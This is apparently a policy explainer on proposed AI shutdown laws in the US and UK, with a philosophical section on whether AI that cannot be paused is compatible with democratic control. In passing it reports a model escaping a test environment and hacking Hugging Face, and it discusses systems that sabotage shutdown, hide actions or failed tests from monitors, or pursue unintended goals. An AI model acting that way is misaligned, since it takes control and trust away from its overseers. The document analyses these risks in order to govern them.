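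Security teams protested the loudest. Nearly 150 of the field's leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter's organiser, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. Krikorian, who wrote *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, is the technology chief of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. An earlier Mythos model had found 271 bugs that Firefox's programmers fixed in a single release.

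His other figures suggest that the suspension itself may have hurt defenders less than this implies. By late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, which had fixed 97 of them. With about 1,500 known flaws still to fix, defenders could keep busy for 18 days without a tool for finding more, although they also lost its help with the repairs. The extra false alarms may matter more, because they affect routine security work for as long as the new classifier stays in place.

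The order also affected OpenAI, which had not received it. In late June the company limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the US government had approved, after a request from the administration, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Pre-release testing was still officially voluntary, and in July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models.

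## What would the proposed shutdown laws do?

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive AI models to be able to fully shut down every copy they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Members of the US Congress and the British Parliament have since proposed laws that would go further, requiring companies to prepare for a shutdown and allowing a minister to order one.

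### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US market prices for cloud computing. A company must comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

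Both the cost and revenue thresholds could have odd effects. If cloud prices halved, a model developed with $150 million of computing would cost $75 million at the new price and might fall outside the law, although it would be just as capable. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, every model is exempt in the year of its launch, because it earned nothing the year before. Claude Fable 5 would have been exempt for all of 2026. A court would probably avoid this by counting a company's revenue from all its systems above the cost threshold. Even then, a new company could release a powerful model and stay exempt until the January after it had earned $500 million. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the Secretary could fix these problems without a new law.

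Amazon might have to comply along with Anthropic, because it runs its own copy of Claude. The law probably doesn't cover a company that only publishes weights, since a download is not much like a hosted service.

### What companies would have to be able to do

The Act would require the companies it covers to have the technical ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Stopping inference matters most for a model that only the company's own staff and agents use, because cutting off customers would not affect it.

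The bill also borrows graduated "deployment corrections" from O'Brien and colleagues. It lists throttling, disabling a capability, suspension, shutdown, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. Throttling could apply to inference speed, users' access or the system's computing power. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), described the ability to throttle as a requirement, but under the bill the Secretary only has to consider requiring these steps when writing the rules.

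The Secretary could order any "proportionate" action in an emergency, which might well include a rollback to an earlier version. But the company might have nothing to restore unless the rules had already required it to keep that version ready.

The bill is also lenient about technical defects. A defect that puts a company in breach does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If a company tried to comply with a shutdown order and found that a software fault kept thousands of agents running, the company could apparently take four weeks to fix the fault without being fined. That is longer than the whole suspension of Fable 5. The grace period makes sense for faults found in drills, but the bill does not require drills.

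### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
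- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing, including "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults.

The danger of an incident is therefore not enough. The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the list of graduated measures that the Secretary must consider. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, nevertheless praised the bill in Lieu's announcement for letting the government act when a deployed system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe. If testers found that a released model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the Secretary would have to wait for one of the four incidents or rely on another law.

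For the fraud gangs, that wait could be nearly six days. A gang with 100 accounts, each taking €7,400 an hour, would need 135 hours of non-stop calls to steal €100 million. Even then, the Secretary would have to treat the gang's calls as conduct that the developer did not intend.

Concealment, by contrast, has no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that hid a failed test from its monitoring software might qualify. The Secretary could therefore give an order over a trivial deception but not over a serious danger that everyone could foresee. The proportionality requirement would limit the response to a trivial incident, but the order has to be proportionate only to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to weigh the harm that the order itself might do, and it mentions disruption of critical infrastructure only as something to consider when writing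 the rules.

The Secretary might also learn of an incident late, because companies would have 15 days to report one.

### Would the incidents behind the bill qualify?

Lieu's office said the bill addresses problems caused by two recent incidents. In the first, the Commerce Department had to use an export law for the June order. In the second, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face.

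OpenAI's incident began in a test, so the company could argue that the exclusion for structured testing applies. The Secretary could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The Secretary's reading seems better, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could still argue that the term covers a test that goes wrong.

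The Secretary would then have to show that one of the four kinds of incident had occurred. Loss of control fits best, although the fit depends on what the model was trying to do. If the model broke into Hugging Face to complete the task OpenAI had set, the company could say it had intended the goal and objected only to the method. The bill's examples of loss of control help the Secretary, because they include a system that alters safety restrictions without authorisation or disobeys instructions in a "high-stakes context".

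The bill might not cover the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because its definition of a covered company refers to technology the company makes available to others. That would exclude the kind of model for which an order to stop inference is most useful.

A court would probably uphold an order over the Hugging Face break-in, but the company would have respectable arguments against it. Most of those arguments would fail if the law stated that an escape from a test counts as an incident, whether or not the model is on sale.

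The Act would clearly not have authorised the June order. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but the model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors or pursued a goal of its own, and nobody had shown $100 million of damage. The Act would not prevent a similar order either, because it leaves the export-control powers in place.

### Appeals and fines

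A company that receives an order must obey it while appealing. The third column of the table applies the bill's time limits to the order of 12 June.

| Step | Time limit | Latest date in the June case |
|---|---|---|
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order | 14 June |
| The Secretary decides; silence counts as a refusal | Five days after the request | 19 June |
| The company asks the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | 60 days after the order | 11 August |

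Asking the Secretary to reconsider does not suspend the order, and the bill doesn't say that a court challenge would. The company would have to persuade the judges to suspend it, and the bill sets no deadline for their decision. The bill also sets no end date for the order and does not say what a company must do to have it lifted, which was one of the main complaints in June.

While an order is in force, the company must keep the model weights and activity records, tell users how the order affects them and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or technical data. Such checks would have helped Italy's regulator, which could not tell why DeepSeek's app had disappeared.

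A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. The maximum daily fine is about 11% of that daily revenue. For the smallest company the Act covers, with revenue of $500 million a year, the same fine would be almost 15 times its daily revenue.

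Anthropic would still have good reasons to obey. The filing showed an operating loss for the quarter, so the company could not easily absorb $20 million a day, and obeying an order against one model would put only part of its revenue at risk. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue. A company that ignored the resulting court order would be in contempt, which is probably a stronger threat than the fine. But the Secretary can impose the fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so neither threat would work within hours. A fine set as a share of revenue would treat large and small companies more evenly.

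### Alex Sobel's clause on data centres

The British proposals are amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly meant to protect services such as health, energy and water from cyberattacks. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked on his amendment with the campaign group ControlAI, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

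The Commons debated the clause on 16 June, four days after the American order against Claude. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that another Labour MP, Chi Onwurah, cited that order as a warning about depending on foreign suppliers.

Sobel (2026), in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed that regulations could let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

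- something has compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
- an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it;
- the compromise is reasonably likely to lead to a catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

A British minister could thus act before the catastrophe happened, which the American Secretary could not, but only if a network had been compromised. A model that helped someone design a virus would not meet that test, and neither would the fraud gangs, who persuade pensioners to hand over money without breaking into anything.

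Data centres would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency drills. Before restarting after a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The AI Kill Switch Act requires neither the drills nor these steps. The drills are probably the most useful part of the clause, since a company that has never practised a shutdown is likely to discover faults in the process during an emergency.

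The minister would have to give Parliament a report within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. The American bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline.

The High Court could confirm, change or cancel measures and award compensation, but as drafted this applies only when the minister enforces the preparatory duties, for example by closing the premises of an operator that refuses to install the equipment. An operator challenging the shutdown order itself would have to use ordinary judicial review, in which a court normally considers whether a decision was lawful rather than whether it was the best one. Similarly, the clause makes it an offence to fail to prepare for a shutdown, but not to refuse to shut down.

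The clause provides only that regulations "may" create a power, so a government that disliked the idea could choose not to write them.

### Lord Clement-Jones's versions

The Commons did not add Sobel's clause to the Bill. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a revised version in the House of Lords with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. The revised clause, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would extend the duties to AI providers, meaning anyone who makes an AI system available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. Failure to prepare could lead to up to two years in prison.

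Including providers matters because, if a minister ordered only a London data centre to stop running a model, the provider could serve the same British users from Virginia. An order to the provider would cover both places, though Britain might struggle to enforce it against a company with no staff or property in the country.

Clement-Jones also proposed giving the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) power to set safety standards for certain advanced systems, inspect them and suspend any that fail. AISI could use these powers when a system's abilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential services, even if no network had been compromised. Of these British and American shutdown proposals, this one comes closest to how California regulates robotaxis, because AISI could act on a failed inspection before an accident.

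### The government's reply

In early September, peers called a kill switch a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, 2026). The government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or others developed it abroad (BBC report quoted in Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

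The government's reply is a good argument about misuse. If Britain shut off a model, a gang in another country could go on using it to attack British hospitals, while the hospitals' security staff lost access to it. The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from a system running inside Britain. If an AI agent that helps manage the electricity grid began switching off substations, stopping it in Britain would solve the immediate problem, whatever happened to copies elsewhere. Sobel's clause covers both kinds of emergency, but the government's reply deals only with attacks from abroad.

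Supporters also argue for the switch on grounds of sovereignty. Sobel has written that Britain is "not sovereign" without one, and he told The Telegraph that the gap between the threats and the country's preparedness was "untenable". But a switch would not help if a foreign government or company cut Britain off, as happened in June. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the criticism that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

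### What the government proposed instead

On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the Bill against AI cyberattacks and loss of control (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He gave near-miss reporting as an example and said officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. He did not propose a power to shut a model down.

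The government tabled its own clause a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details left to later regulations and consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, gives a more dramatic account, in which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. According to Smith, a developer could fall under the law because an energy company used its model.

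The two descriptions are compatible, since investigating incidents requires access to the companies involved. Neither includes a power to order a shutdown. A month later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the "lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment" among ten gaps in British law. It also noted that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law, which partly supports the government's objection.

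The government's own proposal closest to a shutdown power came in August and received less attention in the debate about AI. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that ministers wanted the power to order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier's products or to disable any already installed. The proposal adapts the powers Britain used against Huawei equipment in its phone networks. A minister would have to consider the order necessary and proportionate to a national security risk, but would not have to name the supplier publicly.

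The wording of the August amendments covers any "goods, services or facilities", including those provided from abroad, and does not single out AI. A minister could apparently use them to stop every British power company from using a particular model. The order would go to the power companies, which have offices and staff in Britain, so it would be easier to enforce than an order to a provider in California. It would not affect members of the public or the fraud gangs.

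### The vote of 24 November

The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the Bill on 24 November. MPs rejected an amendment to Lords Amendment 33 by 278 votes to 93, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). Conservatives cast almost all the votes in favour, and Labour MPs cast almost all those against.

This vote was not on Lords Amendment 33 itself and is not good evidence that MPs rejected a kill switch. The voting record does not give the subject of either amendment. No Liberal Democrat voted, which would be surprising if the vote had been on Clement-Jones's clause.

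The Bill was not yet law in early December. The Lords were due to consider the Commons' amendments on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). If the Bill passes, the data centres and digital services it regulates will have to report significant incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The American bill allows 15 days. Earlier notice gives ministers more choices about how to respond.

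### Three other American bills

Three more proposals in Congress would let the US government block dangerous AI models. Transformer compared them in early December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department to evaluate models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws, so a state could still require its own version of SB 1047's shutdown capability.

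Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act the government has to show that something has already gone wrong. Under the MONITOR Act, Fable 5 would have needed approval before going on sale in June. But government testers had already examined its safeguards, so approval might not have prevented the dispute.

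The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the regulator could use their evidence to block a model without waiting for the company's own report. The regulator could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The proposal is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it now, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

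Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block models but sets no binding federal safety standards. A company could therefore have a model blocked without knowing in advance how safe it had to be, as Anthropic complained in June.

### The terms of the shutdown proposals

The table compares the AI Kill Switch Act with the British proposals.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Measures | Review | Penalty |
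|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Any proportionate action, up to full shutdown | Secretary, then a federal appeals court; no automatic suspension of the order | Up to $20 million a day |
| Sobel's clause | A compromised network, a link to AI and a risk of catastrophe | A minister, once regulations exist | Shutdown of a data centre or an AI system it runs | Report to Parliament in seven days; High Court for enforcement measures | An offence to be unprepared; no sentence stated |
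| Clement-Jones's shutdown clause | As in Sobel's | As in Sobel's | Also reaches AI providers | As in Sobel's | Up to two years in prison for being unprepared |
| Clement-Jones's AISI clause | Material risk to essential networks and a failed safety standard | AISI | Repairs, restriction or suspension | Appeals, under later regulations | Left to regulations |
| UK government's supplier orders | Risk to national security from a supplier | A minister | Critical companies stop using, disable or remove a product | The minister can change or cancel the order | Penalties under the Bill |

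## Is AI that cannot be paused incompatible with democratic control?

The American and British shutdown proposals are mainly responses to danger. Another argument for being able to stop AI would apply even if AI never hurt anyone. A democracy is supposed to let citizens reverse their decisions, and they cannot reverse a decision to allow an AI system if they cannot stop it.

### The argument and who makes it

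The argument has three steps:

1. Citizens have democratic control over a decision only if they can later revise it through lawful institutions, such as elections, parliaments and courts.
2. A deployed AI system that nobody can pause puts some decisions beyond revision. These include the decision to deploy it and whatever the system goes on deciding.
3. Such a system is therefore incompatible with democratic control.

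This section reconstructs these steps from several writers who each defend part of the argument. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, comes close to making the whole argument. He discusses "weak AI", such as the systems that governments and companies already use, but warns that "strong AI" might "permanently preclude the possibility of control". The Ash Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, holds that people should make a conscious, collective choice about their future with AI. It adds that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever accepts the inputs has already decided where they are welcome. Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* that a deployed system is "exceedingly difficult to roll back" once others have the same capability.

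People may be unable to pause an AI system because copies of it are everywhere, because it resists, or because stopping it would do more damage than leaving it on. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay prompted by a question from policymakers, calls this problem "un-unpluggability".

Democratic control also depends on who can pause a model. In June 2026 the US government could stop two Claude models worldwide, but the physiotherapist in Lyon and her parliament had no say, so the models were not under French democratic control even though they were easy to pause.

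### Nuclear power and the losing side

The first step comes from West German disputes over nuclear power. In 1984 the political scientists Bernd Guggenberger and Claus Offe edited a book on the limits of majority rule. One theme was that a minority has good reason to accept defeat if it can win the next vote and undo the decision. That reason disappears if the decision leaves behind radioactive waste, which Offe said would shape the lives of future generations for thousands of years, like a fact of nature.

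Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, quotes that passage and draws a distinction on which the argument about AI depends. A law is revisable if parliament can repeal it. Its consequences are reversible if repeal can also restore the earlier situation, or one about as good. Consequences can be strictly irreversible, like nuclear waste, or irreversible in practice because undoing them would cost too much. Andrae also quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who said the essential feature of democracy is "that nothing is decided definitively", and points out that this means little unless both laws and their consequences can change.

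Hohnerlein (2020), in *Recht und demokratische Reversibilität*, gives several reasons why a democratic decision should stay open to change. Reasonable people disagree, so a majority could always have decided differently. Debate continues after the vote, and the citizens change as children grow up and immigrants naturalise. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on the same idea in 2015, when it held that parliament must always be able to pass a law that conflicts with a treaty it approved earlier.

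The legal philosopher Reinhold Zippelius disagreed with arguments like Offe's that irreversible questions are a problem for majority rule. He replied that a community most needs a binding decision when its existence is at stake, because people might fight a civil war over such disputes. If the majority may not decide, he argued, some minority that thinks itself wiser will (Zippelius, 1987, in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*). This is a strong reply, but it only settles who should make an irreversible decision, not whether citizens still control the decision afterwards.

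### Correctable technology and the kind master

David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), explained why societies so often end up with technology they cannot change. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, habits and jobs depend on the technology. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve the problem. This is a practical argument about acting in ignorance, and it would apply to a dictatorship too.

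Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, also from 1980, describes two ways technology can be political. A design can settle a dispute in a community, often without a vote. A technology can also require certain political arrangements or fit well with them. Winner's clearest example of the second is the atomic bomb, which needs a strict chain of command in any country that owns one. Bogiatzis-Gibbons applies both ideas to AI. Automated welfare decisions can advance a policy of cuts because they are hard to appeal. Training large models takes so much computing power that it favours a market with a few big companies.

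Winner's second idea is more worrying for AI that must never stop. A country that depended on such a system would have to protect it from anyone who might interrupt it, possibly including the country's own voters.

The philosopher Philip Pettit probably provides the best support for the first step. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave whose master is kind. The state also interferes in people's lives, but it need not dominate them if they can effectively contest what it does. To do that, they need public reasons they can challenge, a way to challenge them, and a body that will hear the challenge and can change the result.

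Suppose a benefits system makes excellent decisions and nobody can pause it. Claimants would be like the slave with the kind master. They would be well treated, but if the system started making bad decisions, no court could stop it. Pettit's theory is about power held by people and groups, so it isn't obvious that software can dominate anyone. The theory clearly applies to the ministry that runs the system, as long as the ministry controls it. If the ministry loses control, there may be no master in Pettit's sense, but the claimants are no better off.

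### Democracies already make irreversible choices

Parliaments declare wars, flood valleys for reservoirs and allow mines that permanently damage the land. If the first step requires every consequence of a democratic decision to be reversible, no country has ever had democratic control of anything important. Hohnerlein accepts that political decisions have irreversible physical and social effects, and thinks democracies have to tolerate them.

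The best reply separates a decision's lasting effects from power that somebody continues to exercise. Germany's exit from nuclear power shows the difference. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, parliament sped up the closure of the country's reactors. The Constitutional Court largely upheld this in 2016, but required compensation for some of the electricity that power companies could have produced under an earlier law. Parliament could stop the reactors, but it could do nothing about the waste they had already produced, which Andrae says will need safe storage for ten thousand years.

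An AI system in use is more like a nuclear reactor than nuclear waste, because it is still operating. A system that assesses benefit claims makes new decisions every day, about people who may not have been born when parliament approved it. The argument should therefore require only that citizens can stop the system from making further decisions, not that they can undo everything it has done.

Even this narrower requirement has to allow for independent institutions, such as central banks and constitutional courts, that voters cannot easily pause. Pasquino (2011), in *The Nature and Limits of the Majority Principle*, calls constitutional courts the most obvious counterexample to the belief that only elections make government legitimate. But judges publish their reasons and eventually leave office, and in most countries a large enough majority can change the constitution they apply. An AI system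 could have similar independence on similar terms, but a system that nobody can stop would not meet those terms, because nobody could ever replace it.

### Laws that bind later majorities

Constitutions make some decisions hard to undo by design. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. Andrae notes that several early American state constitutions, including Pennsylvania's and Tennessee's, declared some provisions "forever inviolate". If a democracy may bind its successors in these ways, perhaps it may also bind them to an AI system they cannot pause.

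Whether a majority may bind later majorities depends on what the binding protects. Zippelius defends majority rule because everyone has an equal claim to judge what is right, and he concludes that a majority may not take away anyone's continuing right to take part as an equal. A ban on abolishing elections protects that right. An AI-run tax system that no later parliament could stop would undermine it, because people could still vote but their votes would no longer affect taxes.

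Hohnerlein is also more suspicious of legal obstacles to change than of practical ones, partly because one generation deliberately imposes them on the next. By that reasoning, a government that intentionally built an unstoppable system would be harder to excuse than one that carelessly let a system become indispensable. Governments can be tempted to bind their successors in this way. Andrae cites economic research on how governments limit what their successors can do, and adds that politicians may want to leave a legacy.

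Constitutional law could protect the ability to pause AI. According to Hohnerlein, one legitimate purpose of a constitution is to guard against the practical erosion of future democratic choice. A clause requiring the state to be able to stop any AI it uses would bind later majorities, but only to leave them more choices.

### Waiting can be irreversible too

Suppose a diagnostic AI would save 200 lives a year, but a parliament delays it for three years because nobody knows how to pause it safely. Six hundred people would die whom the AI would have saved, and parliament could not undo those deaths by voting differently later.

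The 600 lives at stake are a serious objection to delay, but they don't show that citizens would control a system deployed without a way to pause it. A parliament that decides to wait can change its mind next year, but it can't reverse a decision to deploy a system that nobody can stop. The argument concludes only that such a system is incompatible with democratic control, and someone could accept this and still think that the 600 lives matter more.

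The objection is stronger if waiting would leave a country unable to make its own decisions, as it might if a hostile state gained better military AI. That is a reason to build the system, but usually not to build it without a way to stop it. The exception is a defence system whose off switch an enemy could use. A government might reasonably accept less control over such a system, but it would have to show that no more secure switch was possible.

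### When a pause is legal but ruinous

A parliament may keep every legal power over a system and still be unable to afford to use it. Let G be the yearly benefit of scrapping a system, T the number of years over which the benefit lasts, and K the cost of scrapping it. A government that counts only money will scrap the system if

G × T > K

Suppose a ministry replaces its benefits caseworkers with an AI system that turns out to reject many valid claims. Scrapping the system would be worth €250 million over the next five years. In the first year, most of the caseworkers are still available and returning to them costs €20 million, so the ministry does. If it discovers the fault five years later, the offices have closed and rebuilding the service costs €400 million, so the ministry keeps the system, even though the law and the harm are the same.

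Collingridge would advise spending money in advance to make it cheaper to go back to working without an AI system. Suppose a ministry spends €10 million a year on a small trained staff, and this lowers the cost of going back from €400 million to €100 million. If the ministry scraps the system in year five, it will have spent €50 million on the staff and saved €300 million, a net gain of €250 million. Counting only money, the staff are worth paying for if the chance of wanting to go back is more than one in six.

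Keeping an AI system pausable can be expensive, and a ministry that is confident in its system will be tempted to save the money. The current government pays for the upkeep, while a later one may get most of the benefit, so there is good reason to require by law that these systems can be paused.

Even when a pause is feasible, it may not restore what people had before. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites Kentucky, which withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud. But social work there stayed automated, and social workers did not regain the skilled parts of their jobs. The risk grows if people come to depend on AI for understanding as well as labour. *Keep the Future Human* warns that human understanding of important systems could decline as people rely on AI they cannot fully comprehend.

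### Open weights as a way to spread power

The argument seems to count against open-weight models, since nobody can recall them, but these models may also make citizens freer in Pettit's sense. A newspaper that runs a model on its own computers doesn't depend on the goodwill of a company in San Francisco, or of a government that can give that company orders. If democratic control means preventing a few people from holding unchecked power, a model that nobody can take away might help.

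The objection is partly right, because the second step is ambiguous. A model that nobody can recall is different from a running system that nobody can pause. If a city council runs an open-weight model to allocate school places, it can switch the model off at any time. Residents keep control over how their council uses the model, although nobody controls whether the model exists.

When a model's weights are released openly, the public loses control over what everyone else does with it. Newspapers get the weights, but so do fraud gangs, whose victims have no say in how the gangs use them. Whether an open release spreads power well therefore depends on what the model can do. A model that helps people write and argue mostly gives them power over their own lives, while one that helps people attack power stations gives a few of them power over everyone else.

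### Robin Hanson's permanent pause

The economist Robin Hanson makes the opposite complaint, that supporters of strong global limits on powerful AI call them a "pause" when they might never end. The supporters speak as if researchers would soon learn to control such systems and the limits could then ease. Hanson sees little reason to expect this. If the limits last as long as regulators say they are worried, they could last a very long time.

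Hanson also expects the rules to spread. By his estimate, the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a plausible range of three to thirty. At the tenfold rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years. It would cost about $37,000 at the threefold rate and about $37 at the thirtyfold rate. A regulator that kept controlling the same level of ability would soon have to watch small firms and perhaps individuals. No clear line separates AI from other software, so the regulator might end up supervising most of computing. Hanson thinks the scheme would in effect need a world government, because many countries would have to obey.

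His argument is weaker against pausing one system already in use. Italy's block of ChatGPT lasted about a month, and the suspension of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. In both cases the company could take specific steps to restore its service. Those cases do not show that a worldwide halt to AI development would also end, because nobody can say in advance what discovery should end it.

A law can deal with part of the problem by making every pause expire after, say, 30 days unless the authority shows new evidence. The authority would then have to justify continuing the pause, and the company would not have to prove that its system was safe. A government could still abuse the power by renewing the pause repeatedly, but each renewal would be a separate decision that people could challenge.

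Hanson adds that people learn to control things mostly by trying to control real examples. This is a reason not to ban powerful AI, and also a reason to deploy AI that people can stop. Engineers who can pause a faulty system, repair it and restart it can learn from the fault. If they cannot stop the system, they may learn the same lesson too late to use it.

### Three versions of the rule

People who accept the argument could draw at least three rules from it. The broadest would forbid any AI that nobody can pause. A narrower rule would apply only to essential functions, such as hospitals, electricity, benefits and courts. The third would allow irreversible deployment only with special consent, such as a two-thirds vote in parliament.

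| Objection | No AI without a pause | No AI in essential functions without a pause | Irreversible deployment only with special consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies already make irreversible choices | Serious, since much AI exercises no public power | Answered, since the rule covers only continuing decisions | Answered, since the rule permits such choices |
| Constitutions bind later majorities | Answered, if the rule keeps choices open | Answered, for the same reason | Partly answered, since consent today still binds people tomorrow |
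| Waiting costs lives | Serious | Moderate, since a backup often makes deployment possible | Serious, since a minority can impose the wait |
| A pause may be ruinous | Serious | Answered where a workable backup exists | Unanswered, since consent does not make a pause cheaper |
| Open weights spread power | Fatal | Answered, since each user can stop its own copy | Serious, since releases abroad need no consent |
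| A pause may become permanent | Serious | Moderate, since it affects one function and can expire | Moderate, since refusal may last for years |

A ban on all AI that cannot be paused would fail. Millions of people already hold copies of open-weight models, so enforcing it would require the ever-wider supervision that Hanson describes. The ban would also be pointless in most cases. For example, a translation model on somebody's laptop makes no decisions about anyone else, so being unable to pause it doesn't reduce citizens' control over their government.

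The rule for essential functions is the easiest to defend. It applies where AI exercises power over people who cannot easily refuse it, and where the operator can be located. The rule has to define a pause, because an electricity grid or an ambulance service can't just stop. A sensible test would be whether staff or older software can take over within a set time and keep the service at a tolerable level. A benefits office might get two days and an ambulance service two minutes. If no backup can meet the limit, the rule forbids using AI for that function, and some people may die as a result. A parliament might then allow an exception, with special consent.

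Special consent is hard to design because if an ordinary majority cannot be trusted with an irreversible choice, someone else has to make it. The philosopher Hans Jonas considered whether averting a catastrophe might require a benevolent tyrant. *Democratic majority principle in trouble?* (2020) rejects that as too dangerous and looks to an ethics of prudence to judge when an occasional exception to majority rule is justified. Most constitutions require larger majorities for such choices, but even these are controversial. The title of Pardo-Álvarez's *Das Rechtfertigungsdefizit des qualifizierten Mehrheitserfordernisses* refers to their "justification deficit".

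Under a two-thirds rule, 201 members of a 600-member parliament can block a deployment that the other 399 want. If the deployment would save lives, the minority has imposed an irreversible loss on the majority, which is what Zippelius warned about. To change Sweden's constitution, parliament must instead approve the same text twice, with an election in between. An ordinary majority can then get its way if voters still support it after time to reflect, and no minority has a permanent veto. This method is too slow for decisions about individual models, because an election may be years away and a new model is out of date within months. It could be used for lasting questions of principle, such as whether an AI may ever control weapons that no human can recall.

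No parliament can consent on behalf of the world. If a Chinese company publishes a dangerous model, French voters bear the risk without having had a vote. Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, a study of majority rule in the EU, names two preconditions for outvoted minorities to accept a decision: a collective identity and a calculation of their interests. Neither would do much to reconcile the French to a decision made in Beijing. Zippelius would let people who reject their political system emigrate, but nobody can emigrate from a model that runs everywhere. Aguirre wants "meaningful global inclusive discussion" before people hand the running of the world to machines, but discussion alone cannot stop anyone who ignores it.

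Special consent therefore makes sense for deployments that a government makes or licenses. It protects much less against open releases, where a country has to rely on agreements with other countries and on its own defences.

### Knowing when to pause

A switch gives citizens control only if somebody knows when to use it. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes its proposal as more a set of procedures than a physical switch. Those procedures need to include a way to find out when something is wrong.

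Suppose a monitoring system catches 90% of dangerous faults but also raises an alarm in 5% of months when nothing is wrong. If a dangerous fault occurs in one month out of a hundred, the probability that an alarm is real is

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.15

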